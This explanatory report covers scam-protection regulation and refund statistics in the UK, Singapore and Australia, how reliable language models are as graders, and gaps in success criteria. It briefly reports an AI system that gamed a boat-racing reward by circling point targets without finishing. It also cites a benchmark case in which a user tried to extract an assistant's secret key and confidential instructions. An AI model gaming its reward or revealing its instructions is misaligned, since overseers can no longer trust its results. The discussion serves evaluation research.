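An auditor can check most of this without asking anyone what the rules mean. If a customer activated her token at 9 a.m. and the bank let someone add a payee at 3 p.m. the same day, the bank failed to enforce the 12-hour delay. Nobody has to decide whether the customer was careless, and the bank knows in advance what it has to do. The delay probably also prevents some thefts, because it gives the customer time to notice the alert.

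But these duties do little to stop phone scams. The framework covers phishing in which a customer types her details into a fake website or app. It doesn't apply if she reads a passcode to a caller or sends the money herself, which excludes most scams that use a cloned voice. Blocking fake text messages doesn't stop phone calls. A procedure is a good proxy for protection only while scammers keep using the method it was designed to stop, so a regulator that relies on one must also keep checking how people lose their money.

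Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, is much broader. The government intends it to cover banks, phone companies and some digital platforms, including social media. Companies will have to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and must also report scams and respond to customers. An auditor could easily check whether a company has a written anti-scam policy, a way for customers to report scams and a complaints process, but would find it much harder to judge whether a phone company had taken reasonable steps against impostor calls.

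Industry codes are supposed to make the Australian duties more specific. At the start of 2026 the Treasury was still consulting on the codes and on which businesses the law should cover, so nobody could yet compare the law's results with those of other countries. Singapore's duties are easier to check partly because they cover so little. If the Australian codes become equally specific, companies will know what they must do, but the government will have to update the codes as scams change.

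### Refunds in the United Kingdom

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending the money herself. This includes calls from a fake bank, but also purchases that never arrive and fake investments that run for months. British payment firms have had to refund many of the victims since 7 October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review that the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned of its own policies, describes the main rules:

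- The victim's bank must refund her within five business days, with some exceptions. The bank that received the money covers half.
- The cap is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100.
- The bank can refuse if the customer didn't take enough care, for example by ignoring relevant warnings or failing to report the scam promptly. It can't use this exception, or deduct the £100, if the customer's vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.
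- The rules exclude international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, payments for unlawful purposes and disputes with genuine sellers. They also exclude transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless someone else controlled the receiving account.
- The customer must report the scam within 13 months.

According to Ramsey's *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after some banks raised concerns. Frontier Economics found that the lower cap still covers more than 99 percent of reimbursable claims and more than 95 percent of their value.

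#### What 88 percent means

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back 88 percent of the money they lost between October 2024 and March 2026. Banks closed 82 percent of claims within five business days and rejected 3 percent because the customer had not taken enough care. Two of these figures are easy to misread.

The 88 percent is the amount refunded divided by the value of the claims that banks judged reimbursable, so it leaves out the claims they rejected. If a bank receives 100 claims of £1,000 each, accepts 70 and refunds £950 on each of those, its rate is 95 percent. If it rejected another 20, its rate would still be 95 percent, but customers would receive £47,500 instead of £66,500. Banks found only 301,500 of the 438,300 claims to be reimbursable, so the figure excludes nearly a third of them. Many of the rejections may well be correct, for example because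 the customer was in a dispute with a genuine seller. But the bank makes the first decision, and it saves money when it rejects a claim.

Similarly, the 82 percent includes rejections. A bank that refused every claim on the first day would have a perfect record for speed.

Frontier Economics divided refunds by the value of all confirmed APP fraud, including payments outside the rules, and got 65 percent, up from 54 percent before the rules took effect. This measure is closer to what a victim would mean by getting her money back, but it counts against banks some losses that they had no duty to refund. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports a third figure, 97 percent, for claims within the policy's scope. The press release doesn't explain why this differs from 88 percent. The 88 percent may be lower partly because it includes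 some losses that banks don't have to refund, such as those above the cap.

These figures exclude people who never make a claim. In a survey from January 2025, half of APP fraud victims had sought a refund, and 24 percent of consumers knew the policy existed. If the people who didn't claim had lost as much on average as those who did, victims as a whole would have recovered about a third of their money. The true share is probably higher, since people are more likely to claim for large losses.

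#### Different banks, different verdicts

The standard of caution depends more on judgement than any other part of the rules, and banks apply it very differently. One firm used it to refuse over 25 percent of claims, while others never used it. Firms classed between 2 and 38 percent of claimants as vulnerable. Overall refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 percent of confirmed losses, although Frontier Economics warns that some of the variation comes from poor records and from differences in the scams each firm's customers encounter.

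This looks like a problem of reliability, but the figures can't show how large it is, because the banks were judging different claims. The regulator could find out by sending the same 50 case files to every bank and comparing the verdicts. If one bank would refund a woman who ignored a pop-up warning while talking to a scammer posing as her son, and another would refuse, the rule needs clearer wording or better examples. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult on guidance for the caution standard, among other matters, from December 2026 and to publish its decision in May 2027, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

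The European Union is considering a narrower right to a refund. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes a text that would cover customers who pay someone impersonating their own bank. The Council of the EU adopted the text in October 2026, but the European Parliament has yet to approve it. To refuse a refund, the bank would have to prove fraud or gross negligence, so customers would not have to show that they were careful. A mother tricked by a clone of her daughter's voice into sending money would presumably have no claim.

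#### Is a refund protection?

There is a good case for using refunds as a criterion. Refunds leave a record, and they make a real difference to people who have lost their savings. Having to pay them also gives banks a reason to stop fraud, including the criminals' own banks, which generally paid nothing before.

But a refund also means that the scam worked. If a customer sends £2,000 to a scammer who cloned her son's voice and gets £1,900 back four days later, the bank has followed the rules but she has still been deceived. In the survey, 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects, and Frontier Economics notes that a refund doesn't simply remove them. British banks refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly figure since the policy began, but that could mean either that banks had become more generous or that criminals had deceived more people. The regulator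 needs to measure fraud itself to tell which.

### Did fraud fall?

Frontier Economics estimates that APP fraud over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was 21 percent lower in the year after the refund rules began than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* notes that UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19 percent rise in APP fraud losses in 2025. A minister could therefore call the policy a success or a failure, depending on which figure they cited.

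Most of the disagreement comes from how losses are dated. Suppose a man sends money to a fake investment fund in June 2024 and discovers the scam only in late 2025. UK Finance counts the loss when his bank closes the claim, so it adds to the total for 2025 or later. Frontier Economics assigns the loss to June 2024, before the rules took effect. When Frontier Economics grouped its data by the date of the claim and left out investment scams, its results were broadly consistent with UK Finance's.

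The date of the payment is the better choice for judging a policy that began on a particular day, but recent figures are incomplete because many victims haven't yet noticed the fraud. Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, to make the periods comparable. This was sensible, but it leaves out slow investment and romance scams, in which people often lose the most. UK Finance reasonably objects that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture.

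APP fraud losses rose by another 22 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Scams from before the rules took effect are a weaker explanation for this rise. Evidence from a claims company suggests that investment scams take up to 18 months on average to come to light. With that delay, a claim closed in spring 2026 would date back to autumn 2024, when the rules took effect. The increase could still come partly from payments that the rules don't cover. But Frontier Economics studied only the first year, and its result may not have lasted.

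#### Did the refund rules cause the fall?

The rules applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group and looked instead at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, reduced their rates by 52 to 94 percent. The five that had received the least reduced theirs by no more than 23 percent. This is what one would expect if the rules worked, because firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from paying refunds. In interviews, firms also said that the rules had led them to strengthen their fraud checks.

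Chance is another possible explanation for the pattern. A firm with an unusually high fraud rate in 2023 may partly have had a bad year, and its rate would then tend to fall without any new policy. A firm with an unusually low rate would tend to get worse for the same reason. Among the five firms whose customers had *sent* the least money to fraudsters, the changes ranged from a 36 percent fall to a 64 percent rise. Chance alone is unlikely to explain cuts as large as 94 percent, but it could account for some of the difference. Frontier Economics concludes that the policy was "at least partially" responsible. The regulator drops this qualification in its press release and says that the number of scams fell "due to the policy".

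#### Where the fraud went

Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several years of little change. Losses to scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they were already growing before the refund rules.

The policy's net benefit depends on how much of this displaced fraud an evaluator includes. Frontier Economics subtracted payment firms' extra costs of £44 to £56 million a year from the £73 million fall, which left a benefit of £17 to £29 million. It then added £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported, and subtracted the £39 million rise in international scams as if the policy had caused all of it. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier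 Economics still thinks the benefits are probably larger than the costs, because fraud might have grown without the policy, but it couldn't measure this.

Counting fraud is closer to what people want than counting refunds or completed duties, and it is the only one of these measures that gets worse when more people lose money. But it is slow, and competent organisations can disagree about whether the total went up. The British totals also don't separate calls that used a cloned voice from other scams. The regulator plans to publish data in December 2026 on the platforms and services fraudsters use most to reach victims, which may at least show how many scams begin with a phone call.

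A bank's head of fraud can record how each scam began and sort his customers' losses by the date they paid, without waiting for this. He should also include international and cryptocurrency payments. Otherwise the bank's figures would look better if scammers persuaded customers to pay by those routes instead. If he follows the six-month rule, he still won't have a comparable figure for payments made in December 2027 until the middle of 2028.

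## When can a language model be trusted as the grader?

Draft 4 of the bank's criterion relies on two human auditors, who could judge 437 staged calls in a few weeks. But suppose the head of fraud also wants to know how customers handle thousands of real calls, recorded with their consent. Paying people to read every transcript would be expensive, so he would probably want an LLM grader.

Whether a language model can be trusted as the grader depends on the question. When the question is clear and the document contains the answer, the best models tested in 2026 did about as well as trained people. They did worse on long, complicated records. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor check on the first. No model can determine from a transcript whether a payment left an account.

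### How a model grades a call

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator assembles the evidence, such as the transcript of one call.
2. A program sends the grader this evidence and a single criterion, such as "the customer refused to send money".
3. The grader picks a verdict from a fixed list: met, not met, or insufficient evidence.
4. The grader quotes the passage that supports its verdict.
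5. The program combines the verdicts using a rule that the evaluator chose in advance.

The third verdict is useful when, for example, the recording cuts out just after the customer says "let me find my card". A grader that could only answer "met" or "not met" would have to guess. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave their graders a "cannot assess" option and left those cases out when calculating accuracy. This is reasonable when comparing graders, but a bank should count these cases separately and send them to a person.

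A program can check that a quoted passage appears in the transcript, which catches invented quotations. But Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading law exams, that a quotation doesn't prove that the criterion is met. A grader could accurately quote "I'll ring you straight back" as evidence that a customer checked the caller's identity, even though she never rang back.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Suppose a rubric has ten items, the grader is right about each one 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. About 40 percent of transcripts (1 − 0.95^10) would then contain at least one wrong verdict. If the errors clustered in the same difficult transcripts, that share could be as low as 5 percent.

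Averaging the ten verdicts limits the effect of any single error to a tenth of the score. But it can also hide a serious failure, since a customer who does nine sensible things and then reads out her passcode would score 90 percent. For scam protection, it seems better to require every item on a short list than to average a long one.

### One overall score or many verdicts?

The head of fraud could instead ask the grader for a single score out of ten on how well the customer handled the call. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this a holistic rubric in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions.

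The main advantage of separate verdicts is that other people can check them. An auditor can look up the line where a customer supposedly revealed her passcode and disagree with the verdict, but can do little with a score of six out of ten. An overall score may also depend on things that aren't in the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that the stated criteria did not fully explain the variation in LLM graders' overall verdicts.

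An overall score can catch failures that a checklist's writers didn't think of. A customer might keep her passcode secret and refuse to make a transfer, but agree to hand cash to a "courier" the next morning. She could pass every item on the list, but someone judging the whole call would see that the scam had worked. Nagl also describes a test using legal answers written at three levels of quality, in which comparing answers in pairs recovered the correct order better than rubric scores did. Pairwise comparison would be a good way to choose between two training courses for customers, but it can't show whether either course is good enough, which a success criterion must do.

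Splitting a judgement into items doesn't automatically make it more accurate. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist for every text. The grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence. The system then uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the scale people use.

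When GPT-4o graded student essays using RULERS, its agreement with human scores was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Asking the same model for one overall score reached 0.44. CheckEval, another checklist method, reached only 0.45, so in this case a checklist alone made almost no difference. Unlike RULERS, CheckEval was not given 200 human-scored examples to learn from in this comparison. Hong and colleagues say further tests show that the examples can't explain all of RULERS' advantage, but they probably explain much of it. RULERS also did worse than other methods when Llama models graded summaries. A bank will therefore probably need human-graded calls of its own, however carefully it writes the checklist.

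### HealthBench and PaperBench

Nagl reports that since 2025, tests of legal AI have converged on one design, in which an expert writes a rubric for each task and a language model applies it. Two tests that OpenAI released that year, HealthBench and PaperBench, helped make this design common.

#### HealthBench

HealthBench tests how well chatbots answer medical questions, using criteria written by physicians. Most criteria are specific to one conversation, and each describes something a good answer should contain or avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-generated search summaries. GPT-4.1 judged the summaries on 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per summary and a separate request for each criterion.

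To check the grader, HealthBench's developers used 60,896 verdicts by physicians on 29,511 chatbot answers. They compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with the physicians' using a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician call "met", *FP* is the number that only the grader calls "met", and *FN* is the number that only the physician does. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for "not met". If physicians call 90 out of 100 cases "met", a grader that always says "met" is right 90 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47 because it never identifies a failure. Two later medical tests, *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), use the same measure for this reason.

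GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the check on a sample. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. *LiveMedBench* had two physicians grade the same 50 cases and used their agreement as a baseline.

The check also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, while 85 percent of the criteria in the study of search summaries were each written for a single conversation. The grader may be better or worse at those. A bank could make the same mistake by testing its grader only on "did the customer refuse?" and then using it for a dozen other questions.

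#### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its original authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree with a broad statement at the top, such as that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. They split this statement into smaller and smaller requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 items across the 20 papers. The grader passes or fails each item, and the overall score is a weighted average of these verdicts.

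Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They graded attempts at five papers themselves, then compared several models' grades with their own. OpenAI's o3-mini got an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing, and cost about $66 per paper. A larger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. Starace and colleagues consider o3-mini a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. Five papers is a small sample, and some of the attempts were modified versions of the papers' original code, which may be easier or harder to grade than an AI agent's work.

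### Are the best graders as good as people?

RuverBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tests more directly whether models can apply a single criterion correctly. Each of its 2,458 cases contains an AI system's output, one rubric item, and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern coding agents' work. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, and the team then rechecked the evidence where the groups disagreed. The labelling took about 500 hours.

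Peng and colleagues measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the share of true passes that it recognises and the share of true fails that it recognises. Random guessing gets 50 percent. The results for the best models were close to those for people:

| | Research reports | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the evidence | about 7,100 tokens | about 49,400 tokens |
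| Best model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Weakest model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) If anything, this comparison favours the people, because the final verdicts started from their own labels. But Peng and colleagues had removed the roughly 6 percent of rubric items that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that gave no date. Both people and models would probably do worse on a rubric that still contained such items.

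Nearly every model did worse on the longer records, partly because the relevant evidence might be scattered among many steps. Some errors came from the grader answering a slightly different question from the one in the rubric. In one example, a user asked a coding assistant to reveal a secret key, and the assistant refused but mentioned a confidential rule in its instructions. The grader had to judge whether the assistant had avoided revealing its instructions, and it wrongly answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. A grader reading the transcript of a scam call could similarly credit a customer for keeping her passcode secret when the question was whether she had agreed to send money.

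An average can also hide a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83 percent on coding overall but only 72 percent on items about tool use. Peng and colleagues found that giving the grader several items at once saves money but reduces accuracy. A majority vote of repeated verdicts improves accuracy, but each extra vote helps less than the one before.

### What kappa measures

Percentages of agreement can be misleading because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

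κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. The two groups of people who labelled RuverBench agreed on 90.4 percent of cases. If each group called about half the cases "met", they would agree on 50 percent by chance. Kappa would then be (0.904 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.81, the figure Peng and colleagues report.

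Now suppose 90 percent of customers in a set of calls refuse the impostor. A grader that marks every call "refused" agrees with the correct verdicts 90 percent of the time, but chance would produce the same agreement, so its kappa is zero. The two pairs of graders have nearly the same agreement rate, but only one pair is useful.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated kappa for 21 models on three public tests, using about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where the grader decides which of two chatbot answers is better, the model with the highest kappa agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that would only lower kappa to about 0.77. The 85 percent excludes pairs that experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include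 them, so the two numbers probably describe different sets of cases. Anyone reporting both numbers should calculate them from the same cases.

Doing well on one test was also weak evidence of doing well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench, which is about human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, which is about whether answers are correct. The bank should therefore test its grader on scam calls rather than rely on a published ranking.

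### Why graders can agree and still be wrong

Repeating a test shows whether a grader is consistent, but a grader can consistently make the same mistake. Norman and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 3 8B, almost always gave the same verdict when they ran it again (a reliability of 0.992 out of 1). But it favoured the answer in one position 69 percent of the time, although they showed it every pair of answers in both orders. A grader of scam calls that was biased towards answering "met" could be just as consistent.

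Asking several models doesn't solve the problem, because their errors are similar. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM graders with two "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no explanation. The graders judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, each with a human verdict. When one of the decision models, Jev, was most confident but wrong, the LLM graders made the same error 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 percent.

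The graders also agreed with each other more than with people on all seven sets of texts that used graded scales. On essays by language learners, the average agreement was 0.38 among the graders in Jev's group but 0.18 between those graders and the human scores. The human raters may have been following unwritten conventions. The models gave lower scores than people on most of these sets, so people may have been more forgiving than the rubric suggested. In that case, better instructions would help. Either way, agreement among three models about a call is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

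Panels of human graders work because people make different mistakes. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging grades from similar models removes their random errors but leaves the errors they share.

The labels that researchers use to check graders can mislead too. In one set of chatbot answers, Rao and Callison-Burch found that always giving the same score matched the human verdicts 60 percent of the time, more often than any of the three LLM graders did. In another set, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human verdicts 68 percent of the time, and no grader did significantly better or worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods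 that could not detect the quality in question reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets. The bank should compare its grader with a simple rule, such as "the customer refused if the call lasted less than a minute". If the rule does equally well, the grader's accuracy is no evidence that it understood the calls.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A grader should give the same verdict if someone rewrites a criterion without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with graders that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it broke a safety policy. The researchers reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, swapping in synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning. The researchers also ran every grader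 repeatedly on the original wording, because verdicts sometimes change even on identical input. Finally, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Grader | Verdicts that changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changes when a strict policy became lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
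| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues' figures show that graders respond much more strongly to real changes in the policy than to meaningless rewording, although the paper concludes that they respond about equally to both. The largest effect of any one kind of rewording was 10.4 percent, while the smallest effect of a more lenient policy was 32 percent, and nearly all of those changes were in the right direction. Rewording had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model tested, though about one in sixteen of its verdicts still changed when the same test was rerun unchanged.

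Even so, a few percent can decide the result when the criterion allows only 2 percent of customers to fail. Small changes to the grader's instructions can also affect its grades. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the grader consistently labeled more answers harmful when its instructions described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator".

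A grader can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its verdict when it should change it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, so that a correct grader would reverse its verdict too. The verdict reversed in only 16.8 percent of pairs in the experiment with Gemma and 32.2 percent with LLaMA, two families of downloadable models. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only in a general way, so some may not have been true opposites. The bank could run a similar test by asking its grader whether the customer refused to pay and, separately, whether she agreed to pay, then having a person review every call where the grader answers yes to both.

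Once the bank has chosen a wording and a model, it should keep both fixed for the whole test. Otherwise it won't know whether a better result next year comes from its customers or its grader.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the bank knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall pass rate. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *s* the share of true passes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of true fails that it recognises. The grader passes a call either because it correctly recognises a pass or because it misses a fail, so the pass rate it reports is

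*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *f* − 1) / (*s* + *f* − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 90 percent of calls, and a comparison with human verdicts shows that it recognises 98 percent of true passes and 70 percent of true fails. The corrected pass rate is (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), or about 88 percent.

The correction is small because the grader's two kinds of error partly cancel out. Out of 1,000 calls, about 882 are true passes and 118 are true fails. The grader wrongly fails about 18 of the true passes and wrongly passes about 35 of the true fails. The pass rate is therefore nearly right, but the bank would miss 30 percent of the customers who needed help. Balanced accuracy wouldn't reveal this either, because it would be 84 percent both for this grader and for one that caught 98 percent of the failures but wrongly failed 30 percent of the passes.

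The correction also depends on the estimate of *f*, which is hard to measure precisely because failures are rare. If the human check contained 20 true fails and the grader caught 14 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 86 percent. The corrected pass rate would then be from about 83 to 90 percent. To narrow these ranges, the bank should include many failures in the set of calls that people check. Staged calls can supply them, though real failures may be harder for the grader to catch.

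When the limit is strict, correcting the total isn't enough, and a person has to review every call that the model marks as a failure. Draft 4 allows customers to accept at most two of 313 impostor calls. If every customer refused, a grader that recognised 98 percent of refusals would still report about six acceptances, and the bank would fail about 95 percent of the time. Reviewing these few calls is little work. Finding the failures that the model missed is more work, because they could be anywhere among the calls it passed. In a staged test, the records from the test account would reveal some of them.

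### What can a model grade from a transcript?

PaperBench usefully matches the evidence its grader sees to the question being asked. The grader reads the code to decide whether an agent has written the right code. When the question is whether the agent has reproduced a result, the grader looks at what happened when someone ran the code and doesn't see most of the code itself. Starace and colleagues explain that reading code is rarely enough to be sure it works. They also offer a cheaper version that grades only the code, but its scores correlated only weakly with those of the full test (0.48 for one model).

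A transcript of a phone call has similar limits. It shows what people said, but much of the bank's criterion concerns what they did afterwards:

| Question | Evidence needed | Who can grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the caller claim to be a relative? | Transcript | A model |
| Did the caller ask for money or a passcode? | Transcript | A model |
| Did the customer read out the passcode? | Transcript, compared with the real passcode | A model, with a program to compare the digits |
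| Did the customer ask a private question? | Transcript | A model |
| Was the answer to that question correct? | What the real relative says | A person, or a model that has the relative's answer |
| Did the customer try to send money within 24 hours? | Log of the test account | A program |
| Did the customer ring the relative back on a known number? | Phone records | A program |
| Was the caller an impostor? | The testers' records, or an investigation if the call was real | A person, unless the testers made the call |
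| Did the customer guess that it was a test? | Recording | A model can flag it, but a person should decide |

If the grader has only the transcript, it should answer "insufficient evidence" to the questions in the table that need records. The bank can test this by including some calls in which a customer promises to pay but never does, and others in which she refuses on the phone but sends the money an hour later. A grader that answers "met" or "not met" fails the test, because the transcript doesn't show whether the customer sent the money.

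Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, and speech-to-text software can get a digit or a name wrong. "Oh, this is a test, is it?" could be a joke, an accusation or a genuine question, and a person listening to the recording is more likely to know which. If the two auditors still disagree after listening, a model shouldn't settle the disagreement, which Draft 4 leaves to a third auditor.

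## Why can a specific criterion miss what people want?

Even if the bank's auditors and its LLM grader never made a mistake, the bank could pass Draft 4 in a way its customers hated. Suppose it gave them an app that asks every caller for a family code before the phone rings. A daughter on a borrowed phone could type the code and get through, while an impostor with a clone of her voice could not, so the bank would probably stay within both limits. But hospitals, schools and plumbers wouldn't know the code, so they couldn't get through either.

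The people who write a criterion can leave out something that matters, as they did here. They may also discover what they want only when they start judging real cases. And once passing earns a reward, people and AI systems may find ways to pass that don't help anyone. Each of these problems has useful remedies, but none works completely.

### When the criterion is wrong from the start

A phone company can meet a target of cutting impostor calls by 90 percent while also blocking most genuine calls from people a customer doesn't know. Suppose she gets 30 calls a month from unknown numbers, 3 of them from impostors, and the company blocks nine out of ten calls from unknown numbers. She will get 90 percent fewer impostor calls, which meets the target, but the company will also have blocked about 24 genuine calls, or nine for every impostor call it stopped.

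One of those calls might have come from a hospital, and others from deaf people who use a relay service such as Convo. The company could block fewer genuine callers by using software that listens to conversations, but then its customers would lose some privacy. It could also let a daughter choose who may call her elderly father. He would be safer, but he would need her permission to hear from a new friend, and he might well prefer to get the occasional scam call.

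It would help to know which of these losses people would accept. Surveys of whether people would do what a scammer says, such as Heiding and colleagues', don't measure this. The company could ask its customers how many genuine calls they would give up to avoid one impostor. It should look at the answers of deaf and older customers separately, because an average could hide a group that would lose much more than the rest. Even then, some people won't know how much they mind missing calls until they have missed an important one.

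#### Why nobody can list everything

The company could add a limit on blocked hospital calls and another on blocked relay calls, but it would never finish the list. Contract writers have the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer doesn't expect to owe a delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

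Success criteria have gaps for most of the same reasons that contracts do. People who write a criterion may not think of a situation, or may decide that describing it isn't worth the effort. Sometimes they care about something they can't verify, such as whether a customer felt frightened. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions, which tell an AI system how well it is doing, have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such mismatches routine and largely unavoidable, so they think designers should plan for them.

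#### Rules and standards

Lawyers deal with unforeseen cases partly by choosing between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Lawmakers work out most of what a rule requires in advance, while courts work out more of what a standard requires after an accident, when they know about conditions such as fog. A rule is easier to apply thousands of times and lets drivers know what is allowed, but a standard works better in situations that nobody foresaw. Singapore's 12-hour block on high-risk banking actions is a rule, while the "reasonable steps" that Australia expects from phone companies are a standard.

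In practice, contracts combine the two. Suppose a man hires a woman to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. She will walk round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the contract has implied terms, which she can work out from law and custom, and that she expects to lose money or her reputation if she ignores them. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes would knock the vase over.

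The best way to handle gaps is therefore probably to combine a rule for the cases the writers foresee with a standard for the rest. The bank could keep Draft 4's numbers and add a sentence: "The bank doesn't pass if its methods stop calls that a reasonable customer would want to receive." A few people from outside the bank would decide whether it had broken this clause, and they could easily judge the family-code app.

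The extra clause makes the criterion less observable because the auditors can no longer reach a verdict just by counting. Different panels might disagree about what is reasonable, much as British banks seem to disagree about how careful a customer must be. The panel would also need evidence about blocked calls. Customers can't supply it because they never hear the phone ring, so the bank would have to record these calls and contact some of the callers.

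Reasonable people can also want opposite things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the vase might be sacred, or that the boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. A customer waiting for an organ transplant would want every unknown caller to get through, while another who has lost her savings to an impostor might be happy to block them all.

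### When people learn what they want by grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build software with language models try a grading tool called EvalGen. The tool used 100 answers from GPT-3.5, which was asked to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. EvalGen suggested criteria, and the participants edited them and marked some of the answers good or bad. EvalGen then looked for automatic tests that agreed with their marks.

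The participants' criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of mistake, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass an answer if most of its items were proper nouns. A participant rethinking a criterion about hashtags said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

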